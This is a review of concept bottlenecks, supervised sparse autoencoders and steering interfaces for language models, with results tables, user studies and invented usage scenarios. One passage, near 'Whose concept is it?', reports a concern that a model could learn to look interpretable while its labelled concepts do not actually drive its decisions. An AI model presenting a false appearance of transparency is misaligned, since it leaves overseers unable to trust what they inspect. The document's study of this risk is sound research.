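Training needs images with labels for both the findings and the grade. One loss penalises wrong findings and another penalises wrong grades. Suppose the second half has learned

grade = 2 × spurs + 1 × narrowing

and an image gives readings of 0.9 for spurs and 0.5 for narrowing of the joint. The grade is 2.3. A doctor who can see no spurs sets the first reading to 0, and the grade drops to 0.5. (The weights are invented.)

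Predicting text from named concepts is harder than grading arthritis, because a grade depends on a few findings but the next word can depend on almost anything. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* explains that later designs therefore add an unnamed channel for whatever the list of concepts leaves out. This channel protects output quality, but it also lets the model bypass the named concepts.

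### Reserving slots in a dictionary

A full bottleneck changes the language model, because every prediction has to pass through it. *AlignSAE* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) instead adds slots to an SAE and leaves the language model unchanged while training the SAE. The model was the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, already fine-tuned on invented biographies of 1,000 people. Each person has a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and work city. These six relations are the concepts, so the SAE has one slot for each, plus 10,000 free entries for everything else.

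In the first phase, the SAE learns to rebuild activations in the usual way, without labels. In the second, each activation comes with a label for the relation that the question asks about, and the loss becomes

loss = reconstruction + 0.001 × sparsity + binding + 0.01 × decorrelation + 0.5 × answer prediction

The first two terms are those of an ordinary SAE, except that the sparsity penalty applies only to the free entries.

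Binding puts each concept in its own slot. It turns the six slot values into shares that add up to 1 and penalises a low share for the right slot. If a question about a birth city gives a value of 4 in the birth-city slot and 0 in each of the other five, the right slot's share is e⁴/(e⁴ + 5) = 0.92, and the penalty is −ln 0.92, or about 0.09. If all six values are equal, the right slot's share is 1/6 and the penalty is 1.79.

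Decorrelation penalises free entries that rise and fall with a slot. Without it, the encoder could fill the slot correctly but also keep a copy of the same information in the free entries.

For answer prediction, a small extra network predicts the first token of the answer from only the number in the correct slot. This is meant to make the slot useful for answering questions as well as sorting them. The researchers don't use these extra networks when they steer the model.

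To check that each added term matters, they left out one at a time. They measured how often the right slot was most active on questions with unfamiliar wording, and how often they could use a slot to change the answer to a different fact about the same person.

| Term left out | Right slot most active | Successful swaps |
|---|---|---|
| none | 91.2% | 84.7% |
| binding | 16.7% (chance) | 5.3% |
| decorrelation | 68.9% | 4.6% |
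| answer prediction | 17.2% | 72.0% |

The decorrelation row is the most instructive because the slots still identified most questions correctly, but changing their values had almost no effect, presumably because the free entries also held the information. Oddly, the slots in the last row had become useless for identifying questions but could still steer the model, though only at a strength of 100, compared with 2 for the full method.

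Leaving out the first phase hardly affected the slots, but it made reconstruction 61% worse and the free entries far less sparse.

### From birth city to university

Suppose GPT-2 has learned that Maria Lopez, an invented person, was born in Denver and went to Wesleyan University. Someone asks where she was born. At layer 6 the birth-city slot has a value of 4 and the university slot is at 0. To swap the concepts, the researcher adds the university slot's direction to the residual stream:

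h′ = h + 2·v(university)

An appendix to the paper describes a slightly different procedure, which sets the birth-city slot to 0 and the university slot to 2 and passes on the rebuilt activation. Compared with the original copy ĥ, that activation is

ĥ′ = ĥ − 4·v(birth city) + 2·v(university)

Either way, the later layers process the altered activation with Maria's name still in the question. The swap succeeds only if the model answers "Wesleyan University". In effect, the slot changes which question the model answers, and the model has to retrieve the answer itself because the push is the same for every person and contains nothing about Wesleyan.

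One real example is a question about the city where Grace Wendy Rivera works. Steering with the university, major and employer slots in turn gave "Florida International University", "Electrical Engineering" and "Blackstone", which are all correct for her.

The paper gives two success rates for this, 94.8% in the abstract and 84.7% in the main results table, and doesn't explain the difference. The lower figure seems safer because it agrees with the count of 154 failures in the error analysis. It holds only near a strength of 2. The rate was 54% at a strength of 1 and 23% at a strength of 10.

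Failed swaps tend to look like successful ones. When the target was university, the model named a different university in 42 of the 52 failed swaps at a strength of 2. In another case, at a strength of 10, the model said a man's major was geography when it was physical therapy. A user who didn't know the right answer would have no reason to suspect that the swap had failed.

### Two relations in a row

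Yang and colleagues then gave GPT-2 two-step questions, such as "Who is the classmate of the mentor of Barbara?" The model had to name the mentor and then the classmate. This dictionary had 20 slots for relations like "mentor of" and "owes debt to", plus 100,000 free entries.

The slots worked as gauges, since the right one was the most active at both steps every time, but they mostly failed as knobs. At the best strength, 7.86% of swaps succeeded, though that is about three times the rate for an ordinary SAE of the same size. The researchers attribute the failures to changing one token's activation in one layer, when the answer depends on what attention collects from all the earlier tokens.

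If that is right, the official will probably have trouble with a knob for whether a briefing gives due weight to risks. That depends on several paragraphs, so it is more like the two-step questions than like a birth city.

A third test used 91 relations from a database of real facts, such as the capital of a country. The right slot was the most active on 98.7% of the training questions and on 75.7% of questions with new wordings or people. Guessing would be right about 1% of the time. The paper reports no swaps for these relations.

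All three tests use either-or distinctions, such as whether a question is about somebody's birth city, and the binding term favours a single slot. Formality comes in degrees, and a letter can be formal and polite at once. In free writing, steering towards "work city" made the text open with "Dallas, TX" and then continue as an ordinary biography, but the writer wants a change of style that lasts for three pages.

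### Related methods, mostly for images

G-SAE, published by Ruben Härle and colleagues in 2025, also uses labelled concepts to train an SAE on a language model's activations. Yang and colleagues describe it as a concurrent discovery of the same idea. They say their swaps are a stronger test than G-SAE's scores, which measure how well a feature keeps to one concept. Their account deserves somewhat less weight because they are comparing a rival method with their own.

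*Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues, 2025) studies image encoders, which turn a picture into numbers for another model to use. One of those models is LLaVA, which answers questions about pictures in text, but the slots are in the image encoder. The paper is still relevant because it measures how many of the concepts people want can be missing from an ordinary dictionary. An SAE with 65,536 entries, trained on the ImageNet photo collection, lacked 27% of the concepts in one list drawn up for ImageNet and 45% of those in another. Only about 19% of its entries scored above average both for matching a concept and for steering.

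They deleted the weakest entries, kept 30,000, and trained slots for the concepts that were missing. Another model supplied the labels. These are the scores with LLaVA, on scales from 0 to 1:

| Entries | Match to a concept | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| the whole original dictionary | 0.154 | 0.198 |
| the 30,000 kept | 0.238 | 0.263 |
| the new slots | 0.323 | 0.231 |
| kept entries and slots together | 0.244 | 0.261 |

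The paper reports average gains of 32.1% in interpretability and 14.5% in steering across several models. In the table, nearly all of the gain for LLaVA seems to have come from deleting bad entries. The slots were the easiest entries to read, but they steered slightly less well than the entries the researchers kept. That comparison is slightly biased against the slots, because the researchers kept those entries partly for their steering scores. The slots also cover concepts that would otherwise have had no knob.

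El Harzli, Wallner and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations*, give each concept a block of ten numbers and fix that block at zero for every prompt that lacks the concept. They use neither an encoder nor a sparsity penalty. They trained the system on about 1,500 prompts for the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5, and it changes a picture by editing the encoding of its prompt. Swapping brown hair for blond worked in all of the more than 50 images they checked, including combinations absent from the training prompts. They say that hair colour may be an easy case and that other parts of the picture sometimes changed too.

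### A language model built on 33,000 concepts

Some language models have a concept bottleneck built in. CB-LLM, from Chung-En Sun and colleagues (2024), used concepts that ChatGPT wrote for particular datasets, such as sports and business for news stories. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* calls such lists far too narrow for a general model.

That report comes from Guide Labs, which built Steerling-8B, a model with about 8 billion parameters and more than 33,000 named concepts. Nobody could label the training text by hand for so many concepts, so the company split 6.6 million documents into 44 million short passages and had an existing language model tag each one. It then clustered and filtered the 14 million distinct tags to produce the list of concepts, and used another model to apply the list to over a trillion tokens.

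The tags for web text cover tone and purpose as well as subject, so the writer has a good chance of finding something like formality. The official has a worse chance because the passages are only about 150 tokens long.

Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model, which learns by filling in hidden tokens. The bottleneck comes after the last layer. *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026) lays out the steps. The model compares each token's list of numbers with two sets of concepts, one learned from labels and one without, and combines the results. It then takes this concept information out of the original list, which leaves a residual, and adds the concept information back. The score of a possible next token y is therefore a plain sum:

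score(y) = contribution of concept 1 + contribution of concept 2 + … + residual

Suppose "Regards" has a score of 3.0, of which 1.2 comes from formality, 0.8 from other concepts and 1.0 from the residual. Halving the formality contribution lowers the score to exactly 2.4, because no later layers can alter the effect, as they can when somebody steers an ordinary model halfway through. But the effect is exactly predictable only for the next token. If the change leads the model to choose a different word, that word passes through the whole model and affects everything that follows.

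In Guide Labs' training runs, which spanned a thousandfold range of computing power, models with the concept layer did slightly worse than the same models without it, and the gap did not grow with more computing power. Steerling-8B scored within about 10% of the average of similar-sized open models that had used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. This comparison can't isolate the effect of the concept layer, because the other models also had more training. The company made all of these measurements itself.

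### An outside test in medical triage

When Guide Labs released its model in February 2026, the company claimed in *Steerling-8B* (2026) that concept steering could replace thousands of safety training examples. A month later, in *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested the steering on a medical task in which the model read descriptions of patients and had to identify who needed urgent action.

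Steerling-8B caught 47 of 132 dangerous cases written by a physician and missed the other 85. For each case, the researchers set new values for the 20 concepts whose activations differed most between caught and missed dangers of that kind.

| Change | Missed dangers corrected (of 85) | Caught dangers lost (of 47) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 danger-related concepts set to 0 | 17 | 25 |
| the same concepts set to a high value from the caught cases | 19 | 24 |
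| random concepts set to 0 | 26 | 29 |

Steering with the danger-related concepts lost more correct detections of danger than it gained, and the result was statistically no different from changing concepts at random. Turning the concepts off also worked about as well as turning them up, so it is doubtful that they controlled whether the model detected danger.

The test has some weaknesses as evidence about named knobs. The researchers chose concepts by their activations, not their names, and in ordinary dictionaries this method often finds features that track a concept well but control the output poorly. Nobody tried turning up a concept named "medical emergency", if there is one. Guide Labs described the release as a base model, meaning it wasn't trained to follow instructions, so it may have struggled with the task regardless of its concepts. The paper specifies non-random word choice for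 only two of its other experiments, so chance may explain some of the changed answers.

Still, it is the only outside evidence here, and it is discouraging. In the same study, a steering vector in Qwen 2.5 7B, an ordinary model, corrected 19 of the 79 dangers the model had missed and made it miss only 4 of the 65 it had caught.

### More in the slot than its name

A slot can carry information not described by its name, a problem known as concept leakage. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* gives the example of a "sports" concept that also encodes gender. Turning that concept down would still change the scores by exactly the predicted amount, but somebody who wanted less sport in a text would also be changing how it treats men and women.

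Training can discourage leakage with labels that tie the slot to its concept and penalties that keep it separate from the other entries. This helps when the examples vary enough. But if the official's twenty good briefings all end with cautious recommendations, her slot will probably learn caution as well, just as a steering vector would. A decorrelation penalty can't separate two things that always occur together. It might even make the leakage worse, because an entry for caution would rise and fall with her slot, and training could reduce the penalty by emptying that entry and representing caution in the slot instead.

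AlignSAE's answer-prediction term encourages some leakage, because it rewards a university slot whose exact value hints at *which* university. A reader would take that value to mean how strongly the question concerns universities. Little seems to have leaked in practice, since the term ended at about 3.4, which is equivalent to choosing among 30 equally likely first words. A formality slot would do better without such a term, because its value must represent only the amount of formality.

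### Whose concept is it?

Another objection is that training may create a slot that matches a single concept, and that this slot may not correspond to any unit the model had before. Yang and colleagues agree that the one-to-one match comes from their training objective, but they take their results as evidence that the model holds the relevant information in an accessible form.

A forum post about *Steerling-8B* raises a similar concern. If training rewards the model for activating the right labels, it could learn to look interpretable while the labelled concepts have no real effect on its decisions. The model's design partly addresses this, because every score includes the concepts' contributions. But the design doesn't guarantee that the concept labelled "formality" represents formality, or that the important contributions don't come from the residual or the unnamed concepts.

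If the slot makes the writer's letter less formal and changes nothing else, he has no reason to care whether the unit came from GPT-2 or from a person. Concept swaps are the right test for him, and AlignSAE passes that test on simple questions.

This matters more to the official because she also wants a gauge. A slot trained on her labels will show whether the activations resemble those from briefings she approved of, but that information might not affect how the model chooses among the options. This happened with the two-step questions, where every concept was identified correctly but fewer than one in twelve swaps succeeded.

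### Known concepts and unknown ones

The most basic limitation is that someone has to know the concepts beforehand and be able to label them. Yang and colleagues say their method suits fields with an agreed list of well-defined concepts, such as biomedicine, finance and law, and they leave vaguer concepts for later. "Employer" is well defined enough to label easily, but two experienced officials might disagree about whether the same briefing gives "due weight to risks".

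Kenny Peng and colleagues made a related argument in 2025, in the position paper that recommends SAEs for discovering concepts. They noticed that the disappointing results for SAEs mostly come from tasks where people already know the concept they want to detect or steer with. Methods that use labelled examples tend to do better on those tasks. The good results come from tasks where nobody yet knows which concepts to label, such as generating hypotheses about a large body of text. They conclude that unsupervised dictionaries such as SAEs should be used to discover unknown concepts, and other tools to act on known ones.

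AxBench fits this division well, as do the ImageNet concepts missing from a dictionary trained on ImageNet. Concept slots also fit, since they are in effect another way of using labels. But the division is not completely strict. Features picked for their effects can steer fairly well, and most of these designs keep unassigned entries alongside the named ones. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) reports that the model developed thousands of concepts it had not been trained on, including British spelling and the word "you" across six languages.

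The official could use both methods in turn. An unsupervised dictionary might show her that the model represents risks to the budget separately from risks to people, a distinction missing from her labels for the forty briefings. She could then relabel the briefings and ask for two slots, one for each kind of risk.

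## Can writers and decision makers use these knobs?

In experiments so far, most of the people setting the knobs were researchers running batches of test prompts. A writer with one letter to fix needs an interface for finding a knob, setting it and seeing its effect, without having to learn how the model works internally.

### Where people can turn a feature

Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*, from September 2024, describes a chat program that let users adjust dictionary features in Llama 3 8B. The program estimated which features had contributed most to a word in the answer and offered those as knobs. The user could set each feature anywhere between plus and minus the highest value it had reached in a sample of text.

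This spares the user from guessing a feature's label, because he starts from an answer he wants to change. But the labels were often poor for the features that mattered most. Many influential features are active on punctuation or on the special tokens that mark turns in a chat. Claude, which wrote the labels, tended to name these features after those tokens and miss what the features record about the conversation.

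Goodfire later offered similar tools to developers under the name Ember. In February 2026 it added a notice that it had deprecated its SAE demo and API, so they are no longer a reliable basis for a working routine.

Neuronpedia is still running. Users can search its more than 50 million features and other directions by the meaning of their labels, or by running a text through a model to see which ones respond. The steering tool works with chat and reasoning models, and users can set the strength, the temperature (how random the choice of each token is) and the random seed. The site also hosts a dictionary that Goodfire made for the larger Llama 3.3 70B.

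A 2024 prototype edited sentences directly instead. It turned a sentence into a single list of numbers, changed one dictionary feature in that list and turned the result back into text. This could turn a statement into a question, but simply shifting the numbers along a feature's direction often rewrote much of the sentence.

### An invented session: the writer's letter

In the made-up session below, the writer has a letter telling customers to book a repair by 14 March. Most of the problems in the session resemble something from an experiment.

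Steering acts on a model while the model generates text, so it can't edit an existing letter in place. A writer who wants to make a letter less formal first has to paste it into a prompt and ask for a rewrite. He could request the change in that same prompt by adding "less formally."

He searches Neuronpedia for "formal" and finds "formal correspondence", "official letters and formal correspondence" and "legal boilerplate". The search can miss the feature with the best effect on his letter, because that feature may have a label about full stops, as the conscientiousness feature in the personality study might.

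A writer may find two features that look like the same knob. Goodfire found that some features were easy to steer with, while others that looked very similar had little or no effect. Its researchers suspect that the model spreads some features over several layers, so a dictionary for one layer captures only part of them. The writer has to try both features on the same paragraph, and he may give up too early if he starts with the weak one.

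Next the writer sets the strength. He wants less formality, and reducing a behaviour is harder than adding one. In the Llama 3 preview, one feature was normally enough to add a behaviour, but removing a behaviour often meant turning down several nearly identical features. If only one is turned down, the model may partly restore the behaviour, so he turns both features down. At −2 he sees no difference, at −5 the letter becomes less formal, and at −9 the text starts to repeat. He could instead turn up a feature for casual conversation, at the risk of getting slang.

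When he compares the drafts, he should keep the seed and temperature the same, or he may credit the knob for wording that came from chance. Even then, he would learn much more from five drafts with the knob at zero and five at −5 than from one of each.

The draft he likes best opens with "Hi there" and uses contractions. It also drops the date from the request for customers to book, leaving only "soon". A display that highlights every changed word would mark most of a rewritten letter, so he could easily overlook the missing date. He would do better to list the facts that must stay in the letter (the date, the price, the phone number) and check each one.

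### An invented session: the official's briefing

The official has a briefing on a proposal to close a small hospital's emergency ward at night. She searches for "weighing risks" and finds "warnings about danger", "financial risk" and "risk assessment documents". None of these is the concept she wants, but nothing on the screen shows this, and she turns up "risk assessment documents". The new briefing has a longer section on risks and more alarming adjectives, but its recommendation is the same.

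She could test whether the knob changes how the model weighs risks by varying the proposal, since comparing the two briefings won't show this. In one version the next hospital is 15 minutes away, and in the other it is 50. If the knob gives risks more weight, the recommendation should depend more on that distance with the knob up than with the knob at zero. If turning it up only makes both briefings gloomier, the knob controls tone. She would need to repeat the test with several proposals, which is a lot of work for someone who wanted one briefing.

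### A dashboard of the user

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, tested TalkTuner, an early interface of this kind. It displayed what Llama 2 Chat 13B had inferred about the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, as read by linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on the model's activations. The user could also set any of these four attributes, and TalkTuner would then shift the activations in a matching direction and generate a new answer.

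Nineteen people asked for advice on a party outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. They used a plain chatbot, one with a display-only dashboard, and one with a dashboard they could control. After six turns, 78% of the dashboard's readings for age, gender and education matched what people had said about themselves. Over whole conversations, the readings were more accurate for men (70.4%) than for women (58.6%).

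A gauge reading that was wrong about the user could still show what the model had inferred. One man saw that the chatbot had classified him as a woman, which explained why it kept suggesting dresses.

Nearly half of the participants found biased answers by changing the settings. One had asked for a ten-day trip to the Maldives, and the chatbot cut it to eight days when he set socioeconomic status to low. In the researchers' own tests, the model first suggested direct flights to Hawaii, but with the same setting it answered that there were none. A setting about the user had changed facts in the answer, much as the formality knob had removed the writer's deadline.

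Participants were more willing to use the dashboard again than the plain chatbot, and five said without being asked that they preferred the dashboard's controls to writing prompts. But sixteen of the nineteen were students or researchers, and the study did not measure whether anyone got a better outfit or itinerary. The study's best evidence supports using the dashboard to find out how a model treats people.

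### Slider, eye test or guesswork

*Steerable Chatbots* (Bo, Passarella-Ward and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of setting a knob. Fourteen people used Gemma 2 9B to plan gifts, a holiday, a restaurant visit and a week's cooking. Each task had one knob, such as budget versus luxury for gifts, and the researchers took its direction from a probe. Before starting, participants rated where their preference lay.

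One interface let people set the strength with a slider from −100 to 100. Another showed them pairs of answers and adjusted the strength towards the ones they preferred. A third inferred the strength from their complaints during the conversation. The researchers compared these interfaces with a chatbot that people could only prompt. They scored each answer by how closely it resembled Yelp reviews of, for example, cheap or expensive places.

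| How the strength was chosen | Correlation between strength and answers | Correlation between stated preference and answers |
|---|---|---|
| Slider | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| Pairs of answers | 0.04 | 0.59 |
| Inferred from messages | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| Prompts only | no knob | 0.11 |

The answers in the second row matched people's preferences best, yet they had almost nothing to do with the strength of the knob. People could still type requests, which probably explains much of the match. One participant's calibration ended far towards "budget" by mistake, and they made up for it by repeatedly asking for designer gifts. So the 0.59 is poor evidence that the knob helped.

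The slider has a better claim, but participants did not rate any of the three steered interfaces significantly above prompting for satisfaction, control or likelihood of using it again. They expected the steered interfaces to remember their preferences better. Every participant's favourite was a steered interface. Six chose the slider, five the inferred setting and three the pairs. Bo and colleagues acknowledge that their prompting baseline was weak, since it gave people no help describing what they wanted.

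Some participants couldn't tell what the slider's numbers meant. One preferred to compare answers rather than choose "a word that you and the AI are defining differently". Comparing answers would suit the official, who would probably find it easier to say which of two briefings treats risks properly than to choose a number for risk.

### Sliders for a draft

*DimSteer* (Mallavarapu and Gu, 2026) is the study closest to the writer's problem. Its program has the model answer the same prompt 30 times and averages the activations within each answer. It then uses principal component analysis to find up to three directions along which the answers differ most. A language model compares the texts at the two ends of each direction and names the direction in one or two words. These names describe differences between texts the model has written, unlike most dictionary labels, which describe texts it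 has read.

Sixteen people who were used to writing with AI revised five short texts twice, once with prompts and once with sliders. Both methods used Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model. A "Formality" slider appeared for two texts, a message celebrating a project launch and an urgent call for help with a crashed system.

| | Prompts | Sliders |
|---|---|---|
| Mental demand (median, 1 to 7) | 5 | 2 |
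| Effort (median, 1 to 7) | 6 | 2 |
| Frustration (median, 1 to 7) | 5 | 2 |
| Success (median, 1 to 7) | 6 | 6 |
| Average time per text | 5.7 minutes | 3.2 minutes |

The sliders took much less work than prompts, and people felt just as successful with them. But when asked which they would rather use for their own writing, eight people chose sliders and eight chose prompts. Those who preferred prompts liked being free to explain exactly what they wanted. Several people wanted to use both. The full program allows this, but the researchers had asked them not to use prompts while testing the sliders.

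The names seem to have helped people think of changes to ask for, which has little to do with precise control. Fifteen of the sixteen participants said they would not have thought to ask for the same changes in a prompt. One had wanted a message to have "more seriousness" and recognised "Formality" as the right word. Another liked the "Dissonance" slider for a description of a storm and had had no idea how to ask for that effect.

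A program could offer such suggestions without using the model's activations. In a small follow-up, eight other people judged slider names from Mallavarapu and Gu's method and names that a commercial chatbot had proposed for the same texts. They found about the same share useful (81% of the method's names and 84% of the chatbot's). The method's names were more often both useful and unexpected (29% against 17%). But nobody tried sliders based on the chatbot's names, so a slider that just added "slightly less formal" to the prompt might have saved as much effort.

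Isolation was again the weak point. Participants mostly agreed that the labels described what the sliders did (median 5 out of 7), but the median was only 4.5, not reliably above neutral, when they rated whether the sliders changed *only* what the labels described. These ratings are users' own impressions of short texts, and no independent reader checked whether a date or a name had disappeared.

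The directions also covered only some of the changes people wanted. In an earlier test of the same method, the top two directions matched about 44% of the style changes people asked for. Five of the sixteen participants added their own slider, which the program built as a steering vector.

### Dictionary features are still untested with users

None of these three studies used dictionary features, and we found no study in which writers, clinicians or officials steer with them. People might do worse with dictionary features than these participants did, because steering vectors often beat dictionary features in direct comparisons and none of the participants had to search a public dictionary for their knobs.

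There is some evidence that professionals can understand the labels. In *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), a study of medical search, five medical experts read descriptions of 30 features and predicted whether each would be active on a given passage. Their averaged answers were right for 27 of the 30, and the three errors were all active features they had expected to be inactive. However, the study drew these features from the 60 with the highest interpretability scores. The experts also only predicted when features would be active and didn't adjust any of them.

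Jørgensen and Hansen had a small group of people rate text steered with features to check whether their language-model judge was biased. The raters saw only text produced with settings that researchers had chosen. *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs* (2026) uses clinical concepts found inside models to bring the models' answers closer to clinicians' preferences, but this doesn't by itself give clinicians a knob they can operate.

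### Does a clear name earn too much trust?

A user may take a clear name as a sign that the knob works, but Wang and colleagues found that dictionaries with better labels steered only somewhat better. The most direct evidence on trust comes from *Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025), a study in which 80 people wrote the standing instructions for an emotional-support chatbot. About half then saw a chart of the chatbot's predicted traits, such as empathy, formality and sycophancy. The predictions came from persona vectors, and people could not set the traits directly.

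After ten minutes of chatting, participants who had seen the chart trusted their chatbot more than the others did (5.60 out of 7, compared with 5.13) and rated the chart as very helpful (5.98 out of 7). But they revised their instructions no more often than the others and ended up with similar chatbots. They also felt no better able to predict unwanted behaviour, which makes their higher trust a concern.

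The trust result is fragile, though. The group with the chart already had slightly higher trust before seeing it, and the *change* in trust did not differ significantly between the groups. Of seven questionnaire comparisons that could have shown an effect of the chart, only the trust result was significant (p = 0.042). If the chart had no effect and the seven comparisons were independent, at least one would be significant by chance about 30% of the time.

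The chart itself is a better reason for concern. To check the vectors, Karny and colleagues wrote instructions asking for each trait at five levels and measured how well the levels accounted for the scores. The levels accounted for 73% to 90% of the variation for formality, empathy and three other traits, but only 34% for hallucination, the tendency to make things up. The chart gave all of these traits the same kind of wedge and percentage, so users couldn't tell that the prediction for hallucination was much less reliable than the others.

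Removing the names would not solve this. In *LatentGandr* (2026), a study of sliders for generating images, several participants struggled when one slider changed more than one thing at once, and some asked for labels.

Letting people turn the knob may be a better safeguard. TalkTuner's users trusted the chatbot more when its picture of them was accurate, but their trust often fell when they changed the settings and found stereotypes. One woman got better answers after setting her gender to male on the dashboard, and she justifiably trusted the chatbot less. In the slider study, 13 of 16 people opened the view that highlights changed text, and nine kept it open throughout. People check changes when it is easy to do so, but the official can't check her briefing as easily, so a good name is riskier for her than for the writer.

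She does benefit from a named feature, because a colleague can inspect it. Every feature on Neuronpedia has its own page, which shows the text that activates it most and the words it promotes. If she links to that page in her briefing, a colleague might notice that "risk assessment documents" is active mainly on insurance forms. This works only if the colleague takes the time to look and the service stays online, which users of Goodfire's preview can no longer count on.

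A control panel could help with that by showing test results next to each name. For example, it might show "less formal in 41 of 50 letters, date missing in 3" (invented figures) beside "formality −5". A writer who saw this would know to check that the letter still includes 14 March.
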